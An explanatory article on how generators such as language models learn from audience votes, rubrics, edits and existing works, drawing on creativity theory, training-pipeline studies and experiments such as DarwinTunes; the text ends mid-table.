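# How generative AI systems learn from audience reactions and existing works

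## Generators, domain rules and audiences

A generative AI system, or generator, is a computer system that produces works such as stories, images, jokes, advertisements or research ideas. Domain rules are the explicit conditions a work must meet to count as a correct instance of its form, such as the grammar of a sentence, the metre of a sonnet or the word limit of an advertisement. Software can often detect when a generator's work breaks these rules, but a work can follow all of them and still fail to interest its readers. That failure becomes apparent only when someone shows the work to an audience, meaning the people whose responses serve as evidence of how good it is, or sets it beside comparable works, which are existing works of the same kind that serve a similar purpose. How a generator can improve from such evidence is a question for machine learning, but psychologists and computer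 scientists were asking who decides whether a work is good long before today's generators existed.

### Two stories for one prompt

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well software can judge writing. For the study, twenty language models answered a large set of creative writing tasks. One task was to write a short story about neighbours in a city, in which a young person who works from home keeps hearing a strange, rhythmic noise from the flat above late at night. The character finally goes upstairs to complain and discovers something unexpected and poignant about the source of the noise.

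In one possible answer, the noise is the creak of a rocking chair that an elderly widow sits in every night because it belonged to her husband. The narrator apologises, she makes tea, and they agree that people in big cities should talk to each other more. In another, a man kneels on the floor and pushes down on a sofa cushion thirty times, pauses, then pushes thirty times more. His daughter has just come home from hospital with a weak heart, and he practises chest compressions every night because he is afraid of losing count. The narrator, who has been counting through the ceiling for a week, says the next number out loud.

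Both stories are grammatical, stay on topic and include everything the prompt requires. Suppose a hundred people read them and eighty-five prefer the cushion story. Each vote is a reaction, meaning any response to a work that can be recorded, such as a vote, click, rating, edit or written comment. The two stories and a label showing which one readers preferred make up a preference pair.

Researchers have collected tens of thousands of real pairs of this kind. Ying and colleagues assembled 1,800, all from machine-written texts. An automatic screen first removed about 15 per cent of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where a 2 meant complete and well structured but predictable, and a 3 meant original enough to publish. A pair entered the collection only if at least two of three annotators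 agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. In English the median winner scored 3 and the median loser 2, so the typical pair sets a creative text against a competent one, much like the cushion and the rocking chair. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, so the labels may partly reflect a preference for longer texts.

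Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, controlled for length more strictly. They took human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where many users answer the same prompt and readers vote, and removed pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one. Then they read fifty pairs closely. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. Losing stories tended to feel dry or confuse the reader. One science-fiction story, for example, had too many characters and kept switching its point of view. A few losing stories had bad grammar, but most did not. The sample is small and the researchers were reading their own data, but because they had controlled for length, it is fairly good evidence that readers were choosing on something other than correctness.

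### Individual, domain and field

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi spent decades studying where creativity lies and came to think that it does not lie in the maker. In a 1996 lecture, *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture* (Csikszentmihalyi, 1997), he recalled following a group of young artists in Chicago. At art school, the women showed at least as much creative potential as the men, but twenty years later several of the men had won outstanding recognition and none of the women had. Thought processes and personality could not explain this, so he widened his model to three parts. The individual produces something new. The domain is the body of existing objects, rules and notations that the individual works with, such as music or chemistry. The field consists of the people who decide whether the new work enters the domain.

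A field can be very small. In Csikszentmihalyi's account, a handful of leading professors certified that Einstein's ideas were creative, and hundreds of millions of people accepted their judgment. He also cited an estimate that some 10,000 people in Manhattan decide what counts as modern art in the United States. Fields also reject nearly everything. Half a million Americans told the census that they were artists, but respondents to a national survey knew fewer than two living artists on average. Csikszentmihalyi compared the process to evolution, with individuals supplying variation, the field selecting from it, and the domain passing on what survives.

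Csikszentmihalyi concluded from this that nobody can separate a person's contribution from society's reaction to it, even in principle. The obvious objection is that Van Gogh's paintings did not change as demand for them grew. Csikszentmihalyi argued that they became creative only when later artists, critics and collectors interpreted them by new criteria, and he dismissed the question of whether they had been creative all along as "too metaphysical" for science. That answer is hard to reconcile with his own evidence, because the finding that the women in Chicago had as much potential as the men required assessing them by something other than the recognition they later failed to get.

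Despite this objection, a weaker claim holds, and it is enough for anyone who builds a generator. How people will receive a work depends on those people, so a maker cannot work it out from the rules of the form. The evidence can come from people who are not gatekeepers. Voters on r/WritingPrompts are an audience, although they are hardly a field in Csikszentmihalyi's sense because they have no power over what enters the literary canon.

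### Rules, search and evaluation

Computational creativity, the study of computer systems whose behaviour would count as creative in a human, was slow to consider audiences. In *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity*, Jordanous (2014) observed that researchers in the field had traditionally studied what a system produces or how it does so, and had paid less attention to the environment that influences a maker, receives the work and gives feedback. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) shows formally where this gap is.

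Wiggins begins with a universe, U, of every possible work, finished or unfinished. A set of rules, R, defines which of these works belong to a given form, and those works make up the conceptual space, C = ⟦R⟧(U). The double brackets stand for a function that turns the rules into a test, which scores each work from 0 to 1 and accepts those that score 0.5 or above. A second set of rules, T, describes how a particular maker searches, starting from nothing and moving from one idea to the next. A third set, E, is used to evaluate what the search finds. A system's valued output is everything T can reach that passes E.

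The difference between R and T is clearest in Wiggins's musical example. An expert organist can harmonise a hymn tune at first sight in the style of Bach, while a beginning student struggles to do it at all. Both work under the same rules of Bach's harmony (R) but use different techniques (T). E is separate from both, because Wiggins distinguishes between something being an X and its being "a valued X", so a correct harmonisation can still be dull.

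For the story about the neighbours, R would require a short piece of prose with a noise, a confrontation and a revelation, and both stories meet that requirement. T is whatever procedure wrote them, and if one generator wrote both, its search can reach both. A system with only R and T could keep producing stories that satisfy R indefinitely, but nothing in it would favour the story of the man with the cushion over the story of the widow in her chair. Only E could do that. Wiggins deliberately left E unspecified and set aside the question of value for another time, though he called it fundamentally important.

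The omission matters most when a system needs repair. Wiggins uses the term generative uninspiration for a maker's search that finds nothing of value. The usual remedy is to change T, guided by one or more valued works. But he saw no clear way for the system to choose those works automatically, except at random or through an "oracle", which might simply be a user who intervenes. Audience reactions and admired existing works are the practical candidates for choosing them. They would not help a better search succeed if no work that satisfies the rules has any value, which Wiggins calls conceptual uninspiration. In that case, either the rules or the standards have to change.

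Miller and Jhala (2019), in *An observer-oriented theory of creativity for the evaluation of creative systems*, tried to fill the gap by adding an observer with rules of its own. They propose that an observer is likely to find a work creative when it falls inside the maker's space but outside the observer's, and that the effect wears off once the observer has learned the maker's rules. This would explain why a twist that delights readers once may bore them the tenth time. The theory explains novelty better than worth, because a story in a private alphabet lies outside every reader's space, yet nobody wants to read it. To study worth, Miller and Jhala again had to ask an audience. They turned to pilot experiments on people's preferences and modelled how far balance, symmetry and readability account for them.

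### How developers make a generator

A present-day generator has no separate parts for R, T and E. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which its developers set in stages.

Pre-training is the longest stage. The developers first split text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. After "The noise upstairs always began at", the word "midnight" will get a fairly high probability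 and "cushion" almost none.

Existing works therefore enter at this first stage, in enormous quantity: web pages, digitised books, academic papers, encyclopaedias. The model also learns rules from them, although nobody writes the rules down, because most published English is grammatical and a model that predicts it well will mostly produce grammatical English. Audience reactions aren't part of the calculation, so each token counts the same whether it comes from a story that thousands of people loved or one that nobody finished. Barolo points out that patterns over-represented in the training data become over-represented in the output, which is a plausible reason why a generator would produce the lonely widow and the pot of tea before the cushion.

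*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives the whole training recipe for a family of six open models of the same name from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained in the same way on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text. Choosing the training mix involves judging works, but the K2 Team based its choices on predicted benchmark scores, not readers' opinions. Not all of the works were written by humans, as the project's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training text.

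Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower task, usually comes next. In its most common form, developers supply demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers worth imitating, and the model is still trained to predict the next token. Existing works enter the training data as chosen examples, and domain rules enter if those examples follow them. Audience reactions can also enter through the choice of examples. If a developer keeps the cushion story as a demonstration and discards the rocking-chair story, the training data reflects eighty-five readers' votes. Demonstrations give the model examples to copy but no information about what to avoid.

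Reinforcement learning does not need an example to copy. The model tries outputs, receives scores and becomes more likely to produce what scored well. The score can come from anything that yields a number. For the largest K2-Horizon model, a verifier scored attempts at search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It did not score whether readers enjoyed a story, though that can be scored too. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a 2026 paper, applies reinforcement learning to short stories of about 1,000 words. The scores depend on a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or model uses to score a work. A language model drafts the rubric from an expert evaluator's past scores, so that a weaker model can stand in for the expert. The weaker model's scores need not match the expert's, as long as the two agree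 on which stories are better.

A single score can also combine rules with audience reactions. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used such a score to train image generators. One part came from a reward model, a model trained on preference data to predict how much an audience will like a work. This one was trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of competing models. Because votes mostly reflect overall appeal and are a poor guide to missing details, another part came from a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each prompt, such as whether a requested object is present. A further checklist penalised unwanted additions, but only for prompts that called for strict obedience. It would not penalise added flowers, for example, if the prompt simply asked for a country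 road in an Impressionist style.

One of the image generators, FLUX.2-dev, gained 69 points in blind votes after this training. On the standard Elo rating scale, that means winning about 60 per cent of comparisons with its earlier version. The test votes also came from Arena, so the result shows an improvement as judged by the same group of voters whose preferences the reward model had learned.

Developers order these stages differently. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, which trains the generator directly on preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning before its last round of fine-tuning. Preference pairs do not always record human reactions. For two of its smaller models, the K2 Team built pairs from outputs in which the models had got stuck repeating themselves,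 to train away the repetition without needing readers to state a preference.

In Wiggins's terms, reactions that enter through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning change T, the generator's search strategy. The generator becomes more likely to produce the kind of work somebody valued, but the evaluation can remain outside it, with the voters, the expert or the reward model. Whether a system could develop its own standards is a separate question.

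## What domain rules leave undecided

The case for teaching a generator from outside evidence rests on three claims: many works satisfy every rule of their form, audiences prefer some of these works to others with some consistency, and nobody can fully write that preference down as rules in advance. If all three are true, a system that has only the rules has no basis for selecting which of its correct works are worth keeping. It needs evidence from people's reactions or from works they already admire.

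### Two correct limericks

Limericks make a good test because their rules are strict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *There Once Was a Really Bad Poet*, describe five lines that rhyme AABBA, have 9, 9, 6, 6 and 9 syllables, and keep an anapestic metre, in which two light syllables lead to a stressed one. Both of these comply:

> There's a cheerful old baker called Fred  
> Who gets up before dawn to bake bread.  
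> When the loaves are all brown,  
> He drives into the town,  
> And he sells them and goes home to bed.

> A cheerful old baker called Fred  
> Proposed to a loaf of his bread.  
> It was golden and round,  
> And it made not a sound,  
> Which was better than last time, he said.

A program that counts syllables, looks up stresses and compares line endings would accept both, but only the proposal is a joke.

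Wang and colleagues built LimGen, a system that can generate correct limericks indefinitely. It uses a small language model to predict the next word and sets the probability of any word that breaks the metre to zero. It also keeps only lines whose sequence of parts of speech matches a line from a collection of fewer than 300 human limericks. Its makers describe the results as "sometimes even funny (when we are lucky)". They add that the highest-scoring poem is not always the best, so a person may find a better one by sifting through the output. In Wiggins's terms, LimGen has R and T, and a human reader supplies E.

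Wang and colleagues define a limerick as a short poem that tells a "funny, crude or ironic story", so the poem about the baker who goes to bed arguably isn't one. But that definition makes "funny" one of the rules, and no syllable counter can check it. The claim that many works satisfy the rules is false for tasks with one right answer, such as a sum, and a generator needs no audience for those.

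### Whether audiences agree

If taste were private and votes on stories were mostly noise, no model could predict those votes from the text. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven domains: code, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They used records of what people had already voted for, accepted or given prizes to, instead of recruiting raters.

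The researchers measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives .5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A model fine-tuned on stories from r/WritingPrompts reached .79 on stories it had not seen, and one fine-tuned on r/Jokes reached about .75. Experts also agree only partly. When they split the reviewers of papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, into random halves, the two halves' average recommendations had a rank correlation of .54.

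Some of this apparent agreement has nothing to do with taste. In the *New Yorker* caption contest, the finalists' captions had curly quotation marks because the magazine typeset them, while the other entries had straight ones or none. A simple classifier told the two groups apart with an AUC of .996, which fell to .730 after a first round of cleaning. For the stories, the model's score fell from .79 towards .73 after adjusting for features unrelated to quality. That is still well above chance, so readers share some preferences, though the agreement is weaker than it looks from the raw scores.

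### Scoring against a rubric

People often write these preferences down, so the claim that nobody can is the most doubtful of the three. Teachers mark essays against criteria, and competition judges use score sheets. A developer can likewise refine "funny" into a rubric and have a language model score each limerick against it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned this into a training method. For each prompt, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one by importance. In one version, "essential" criteria weigh 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3, while avoiding a named pitfall counts for 0.9. A model judge, meaning a general language model asked to assess a work, then decides whether the output meets each criterion. With c for each answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and w for its weight, the reward is

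r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

A limerick rubric might give 1.0 point each for rhyme and metre, 0.7 for a last line that overturns the reader's expectation, and 0.3 for a surprise that makes sense in hindsight. The early-night limerick scores 2.0 out of 3.0, or 0.67, and the proposal limerick scores 3.0 out of 3.0, or 1. The generator writes several limericks for each prompt, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the group's average. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses a similar reward for open-ended writing, but gives each criterion a graded score instead of a yes or no.

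Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on medicine and science. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best model scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which may favour a model trained that way. On a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7 per cent. Training with a fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse because the list missed what each prompt needed.

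The source of the rubric also affected scores. In a separate test, models trained on rubrics that a language model had written without help scored 32.0 per cent. Models scored 35.9 per cent when the rubric writer could first consult a good reference answer, slightly above the 34.8 per cent for rubrics written by humans. Some of what made the reference-based rubrics useful therefore came from existing works.

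Rubrics also have gaps. One of LimGen's limericks ends with a magician "killed with a magical lipstick", which is unexpected but more puzzling than funny. If its metre passed, it would score .90 on the limerick rubric, much closer to the joke than to the early night. The developer could add another criterion to exclude it, and another for the next failure. A criterion that rewards a twist also stops being useful once every limerick in a group ends with one, because they all get the same mark and the generator learns nothing from it. *RARE* (2026) describes this as a weakness of fixed rubrics, and *EvoRS* (2026) traces a move from broad principles to criteria for each task, and then to criteria that developers update during training.

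### How much of a preference fits into words

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure where this process of adding criteria ends. They divide a preference into a verifiable part, which a program can compute from the text; an articulable part, which a language model can judge from a written description; and a tacit part, which people share but neither programs nor descriptions capture. The rest is noise and personal taste.

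To estimate the parts, they trained models on the same examples with different information. One model saw only the results of programs. Another also saw scores on written criteria, for which a judge answered 1, 0.5, 0 or "no evidence" for every text and criterion. A full model learned directly from the texts and people's choices, with the option of using the criteria as well. The share of a preference that fits into words is then

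(AUC with programs and criteria − .5) / (AUC of the full model − .5).

For story votes this is .165 divided by .292, or 57 per cent. The results for five kinds of popular vote, calculated this way from Spangher and colleagues' scores, vary widely:

| What people chose | Programs only | Programs and written criteria | Full model | Share that fits into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories on r/WritingPrompts | .609 | .665 | .792 | 57% |
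| Academic papers, by citations | .695 | .724 | .888 | 58% |
| Answers on Mathematics Stack Exchange | .575 | .640 | .688 | 74% |
| Jokes on r/Jokes | .634 | .721 | .760 | 85% |
| Answers on Stack Overflow | .638 | .710 | .728 | 92% |

Written criteria accounted for most of the preference in humour, which the researchers had expected to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. One of the strongest criteria was misdirection followed by a justified reveal, which the baker's proposal uses. However, the sample left out jokes under 200 characters, which excluded most of the collection and would also exclude both limericks.

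A low share might only mean that nobody had found the right criteria yet. In repeated rounds, the researchers had several language models study examples that the existing criteria got wrong and propose new criteria. For stories, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the AUC from .607 to .665, and the curve was levelling off at .668. The researchers then estimated what further rounds could add, using a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If G is the gain from the last round and μ is the fraction of its proposals that were new, the undiscovered criteria should add no more than about G × μ/(1 − μ). With a gain of .01 and half the proposals new, that would be another .01. The estimate assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to turn up first, so it could miss a rare but very powerful one.

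Better judges did not close the gap either. Across the tasks tested, an ideal judge would have raised the score by an estimated .031 at most. But the choice of judge affects what counts as articulable. With one set of story criteria, the weakest of five judges reached .619 and the strongest .660.

The 57 per cent figure is not fixed. If the full model's true score for stories is .73, the level it approached after the researchers allowed for irrelevant features, the same formula gives about 72 per cent. The researchers put the part that words do not capture at 34 to 43 per cent. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an expert's rubric might have done better. The researchers do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge, because they identified it only by ruling out other explanations.

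The "verifiable" column needs care too, because only 17 of the study's 940 program-based measures check a definite fact, such as whether code passes its tests. Nearly all the others are statistics about the text. One program meant to detect a plot rewards length, paragraph breaks and verbs ending in "-ed" or "-ing" that don't become less frequent after the first third. The story of the man with the cushion could still score well on it without its ending. The researchers looked for definite facts to check in the stories but found them in only 0.4 per cent of cases, and these checks predicted votes no better than chance.

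Two people then read texts that the full model rated highly and the criteria did not. In 62 per cent of these texts, they pointed to something in the text itself, such as clear writing or a twist, and in 22 per cent to something relative to other texts, mainly novelty. The readers could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further. Novelty is especially hard to judge from one story at a time, because recognising a stale image or character requires having seen it before.

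The gap affects which works a system picks. When the two models chose different stories from a group, people had preferred the full model's choice 1.5 times as often as the other's. Both models also ranked 22 stories about a necromancer. The criteria-based model's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with rising tension and a payoff. The full model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue and a strong voice. Each model ranked the other's top choice around tenth. Nobody recorded readers' votes on these stories, so the example shows how the models' rankings differ but not which is right.

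### Which criteria designers accept

A developer can also ask experts which criteria deserve a place in the reward. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, did this while training a small model to build web pages. Their checks have five layers:

- Hard gates test whether the page builds, displays without errors and avoids known cheats. A failure makes the whole reward zero.
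- Measurements of the displayed page cover matters such as text contrast and spacing.
- Model judges score the page against a rubric written for the task.
- A small tournament compares eight attempts at the same task with one another.
- A panel of three to five senior designers makes blind comparisons. Their choices never enter the reward, but they decide which measurements and rubric items may.

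To be admitted, a signal had to agree with the designers on at least 85 per cent of pairs, react correctly when someone introduced a flaw and then repaired it, and give stable results. When a page built to fool it was compared with one the designers liked, it could score the first page higher no more than 20 per cent of the time. Seven of 16 measurements passed, including contrast, spacing, type sizes and accessibility. Alignment and colour palette failed. Six of ten rubric dimensions passed, but the quality of the copy and general craft did not. The worst-covered area was composition, meaning how the parts of a page work together.

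In one example, a page passed the gates and scored .93 for function, .89 for measured design, .76 on the rubric and .67 in the tournament. These scores were weighted .1, .3, .3 and .3, and after a small deduction for length and extra steps, the page's reward was .77. In 400 comparisons on unfamiliar kinds of task, designers preferred the trained model's pages to the untrained version's 60 per cent of the time. Without tools for inspecting and revising its pages, the trained model kept only 35 per cent of its gain on the researchers' combined quality score.

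The pages also became slightly more alike, with distinctiveness falling from .47 to .454. An unusual page is not necessarily a good one, so measures of originality could not pass the designers' test. As a result, nothing in the reward offset the judges' preference for conventional designs. Requiring every criterion to match expert opinion excluded originality, which matters only some of the time, along with the bad measures.

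### Combining rules with a learned score

Written criteria don't cover everything, so a developer can check the rules separately and learn the rest from people's choices. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why a separate check helps, using a request for an advertising slogan that begins with "X" and has no more than 15 words. A reward model gives 8.9 to a slogan that complies and 9.0 to one that doesn't, so training on that score alone would favour the slogan that breaks the rules.

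Their method uses a reward model trained on 200,000 human-labelled preference pairs. A separate language model lists the constraints in the prompt and checks them. The result is all or nothing: a text that meets four constraints out of five fails. The system then subtracts a penalty, δ, from every failing text in a group, large enough to push it below the group's average. If n is the number of texts, k the number that fail, r_max the highest score among the failures, Σr the sum of all the scores and γ the required distance below the average, then

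δ ≥ (n × r_max + n × γ − Σr) / (n − k).

For example, three texts have scores that add up to 19, and one of them scores 8 but breaks a rule. With γ set to 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. That text's score drops to 4 and the group's average drops to 5, so training discourages a text it would otherwise have rewarded.

Liao and colleagues compared this with simpler rewards on Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model. WritingBench and WriteEval measure writing quality, and ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows instructions:

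| Training signal | WritingBench score | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Learned quality score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Rule check only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training on the rules alone made the writing worse, and training on quality alone made the model worse at following instructions. RLMR improved both writing and instruction following, although training on the rules alone still did better on ComplexBench. RLMR also beat a plain average of the two signals, so the gain depended partly on how they were combined.

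The quality figures are less reliable than they look. Language models produced them, using five written criteria for each task in WritingBench, and one figure is given as 6.35 in the text but 7.05 in the table. In a human evaluation of 200 tasks, RLMR won 45.5 per cent of comparisons with the quality-only model and 33.5 per cent with the plain average; the rest were ties or losses. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75 per cent, which matches neither result. Learned scores are also not always a good guide to quality. On WritingPreferenceBench, the collection of pairs by Ying and colleagues, reward models fall to near chance once obvious errors are removed.

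Written criteria cover most of what voters reward in jokes and probably more than half of what they reward in stories, so taste can at least partly be put into words. But the criteria that worked did not come from the rules of the form. Gunjal and colleagues' best automatic rubrics drew on reference answers, and Choubey and colleagues needed designers to throw out more than half of their measurements. Spangher and colleagues started partly from existing written advice, including professional guidance and community rules, but needed the votes to find out which of it mattered. A developer who relies entirely on a rubric still needs an audience to find out whether it is the right one.

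## What an audience reaction tells a generator

Audience reactions range from a single click to a page of notes, and a generator can learn more from some than from others. *Developing Creativity* (Jennings, 2008) divides what a critic can communicate to a creator into three kinds of message. An evaluation is a verdict on whether the critic likes the work. A correction is a changed version of the work that the critic likes better. A criticism gives the reasons for an evaluation or a correction.

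Jennings builds on Wiggins's E, the standards by which someone judges a finished work. Here each critic j has standards of their own, and creator i keeps an estimate of them. Eⱼⱼ(c) is how much the critic really likes work c, and Eᵢⱼ(c) is how much the creator thinks the critic likes it. Each message changes that estimate in a different way:

- After an evaluation, the creator adjusts the estimate until Eᵢⱼ(c) ≈ Eⱼⱼ(c).
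- After a correction that turns c into c′, the creator makes sure that Eᵢⱼ(c′) > Eᵢⱼ(c) and tries to work out which changes the critic liked.
- After a criticism, the creator tries to fit the critic's reasons into its picture of the critic's standards. If its estimate still doesn't match the verdict, it can ask for clarification.

### Three messages about one story

Suppose a reader gives the rocking-chair story a thumbs down. This suggests that the reader will dislike similar stories, but it doesn't show which similarities matter. The reader may be tired of widows or first-person narrators, or may have wanted something shorter. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and a rating on a five-point scale at most about 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 5), while the story has hundreds of words that could be responsible. If eighty-five out of a hundred readers prefer the cushion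 story, the generator has stronger evidence of which story readers prefer, but still no direct evidence of why.

Suppose the reader deletes the sentence in which the two neighbours agree that people in big cities should talk to each other more. The widow, the chair and the tea are the same in both versions, so the ending must explain why the reader likes one more than the other. The two versions also make a much more informative preference pair than the rocking chair and the cushion, which differ in almost everything.

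Finally, the reader might write, "The ending explains something I had already understood." This criticism also applies to stories without a widow, so a generator could use it on its next prompt. But it is the hardest message to use, because someone or something has to interpret it and decide which other endings it covers.

### Reactions people don't mean to give

Votes, ratings, edits and comments are deliberate reactions, while clicks, purchases and time spent on a page are traces of behaviour that people leave without meaning to judge anything. Traces are plentiful and easy to collect, and developers train on them, but they measure attention more directly than liking. A reader clicks on a story before reading it, so the click is a reaction to the title. Readers may finish a story because it is wonderful or because they hope it will improve, and a reader who loves it may leave no trace beyond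 the visit.

A deliberate choice can be hard to distinguish from incidental behavior. In an installation by the artist Karl Sims, visitors chose among animated forms by standing on floor sensors, and the chosen forms evolved further. A sensor can't distinguish a visitor who is choosing a form from one who has stopped to wait for a friend.

Even a deliberate choice is evidence only about the question the person had in mind. *AI and Feedback*, a workshop volume edited by Osman and Yee-King (2015), includes an experiment by Ghedini, Frantz, Pachet and Roy called the Comic Strip Game. Groups of four strangers wrote dialogue for the same wordless comic strip, one panel at a time. After each panel, the players saw all four texts and chose one to continue, either their own or another player's. Nobody gave an explicit verdict, but players could see whether others had adopted their words.

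The 197 players who finished at least one strip were poor judges of their own work. The texts they abandoned received about as many votes from the group as the texts they kept (0.87 against 0.76 on average, not a significant difference). When somebody else took up an opening line that its writer had dropped, the writer later returned to it in only 109 of 357 cases (31 per cent). Ghedini and colleagues suspect that people become committed to their earlier choices. The wording of the task matters more for a generator. Before the last panel, players were asked to choose the text with the most potential for development, so a popular opening line was a good one to build on but not necessarily a funny one.

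### Breeding music from ratings

A generator can make surprising progress from evaluations alone. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, showed this with DarwinTunes, a program that bred music from listeners' ratings. Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) describes the set-up. The program held 100 computer-generated, eight-second loops of sound at a time. A few domain rules gave every loop four bars, four beats to the bar and the usual Western scale of twelve notes, but any melody in the first loops arose by chance.

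Visitors to a website rated the loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". Whenever 20 loops had ratings, the program discarded the bottom 10 and paired the top 10 at random. It mixed the code of each pair and added random mutations to produce new loops. Over 2,513 generations, the program created 50,480 loops and 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings, an average of fewer than two per loop.

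The researchers later asked listeners to rate loops from different generations side by side. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Two measurable qualities, the clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythm, levelled off at around the same time. The researchers estimated which combination of the two listeners would like best, and the loops stopped improving before they reached it.

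To find out why, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which splits evolutionary change into selection and transmission. Let z be the quality of a loop, w its number of offspring, Δz the difference in quality between its offspring and itself, and a bar an average over all loops. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

The covariance measures selection, or how much more good loops reproduce than bad ones. The expected value, E, measures how much quality changes between parent and offspring. If the loops that breed are 0.3 points better than average and their offspring lose 0.1 of a point, the next generation improves by 0.2. If the offspring lose 0.3 instead, progress stops, even though listeners are choosing just as well as before.

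MacCallum and colleagues attributed the plateau mostly to such losses. Mixing two loops may have separated notes that worked well together, and random mutations may have damaged delicate patterns. In Wiggins's terms, the weakness was in T, the search, but the kind of feedback probably contributed. Listeners rated whole loops, so the program had no information about which notes to protect. If listeners could have changed two notes and left the rest alone, their edits would have provided some of that information.

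The side-by-side ratings are good evidence that selection made the loops more pleasing, at least to people who visit such a website. One of the researchers, Armand Leroi, suspected that many of these visitors were "little ravers", which would explain why the results sounded like electronic dance music. Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that much of the most important Western music depends on how a composer develops material over long stretches. Eight-second loops are too short for this kind of development. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a later review of cultural evolution in music, discusses another objection, that real music changes because musicians transform it with some aim, not through random mutation. Present-day generators are closer to musicians in this respect, because they base their variations on what they have learned about existing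 works.

### Why listeners get tired

DarwinTunes is an example of interactive evolution, in which human judgment replaces the scoring formula of an ordinary evolutionary program. Researchers use it for qualities they can't write a formula for, such as the look of an image or the taste of coffee. Its main practical problem is that people get tired. One person would need 190 hours to listen once to a loop for each of the 85,533 ratings. DarwinTunes avoided this by recruiting a crowd, and the average listener rated about 12 loops, less than two minutes of sound.

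A system with one user has to find something good in far fewer evaluations. It has to use small populations and few generations, so it explores fewer possibilities and each careless rating affects the result more. The problem is worse for works that take time to hear or read. A viewer can compare several images at a glance, but nobody can listen to several loops at once, and a 1,000-word story takes about four minutes to read. At that rate, 85,533 readings would take 5,700 hours, or almost three years of full-time work. One remedy is to fit a function to the ratings a person has already given, so that software can screen new candidates. Another is to ask for corrections, which provide more information per reading.

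### Learning from professional edits

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) argues that edits are better training material than choices between two separate texts. Separate texts can differ in so many ways that the reason for a choice is unclear, and an annotator who thinks both are bad must still pick one. An edited text keeps most of the original's wording and is presumably better than the original.

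To collect such edits, the researchers started from about 1,200 published paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction. They derived an instruction that could have produced each paragraph and gave the instructions to three language models. Eighteen professional writers then edited 1,057 of the models' paragraphs, making 8,035 changes to address seven kinds of problem, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. In one paragraph, a father and daughter enter a restaurant "where the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The editor cut the description of the sounds and added that they have been coming for two years, since the mother died. Expert readers mostly preferred the writers' edits to a language model's edits, and preferred both to the unedited paragraphs, which supports the assumption that editing had improved the text.

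Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model using a larger version of this collection, with 1,282 pairs and a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version. Each of the 1,000 pairs in the training set provided four examples, for a total of 4,000. In two of the four, the model was given both versions, once in each order, and had to pick the better one. In the other two, it was given one version alone and had to predict its score.

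They then tested the model on 4,729 preference judgments from five collections, against an AI detector and a general-purpose reward model. The figures are percentages of correct choices, and guessing would give 50:

| What the pairs compare | Who judged | Model trained on edits | AI detector | General reward model |
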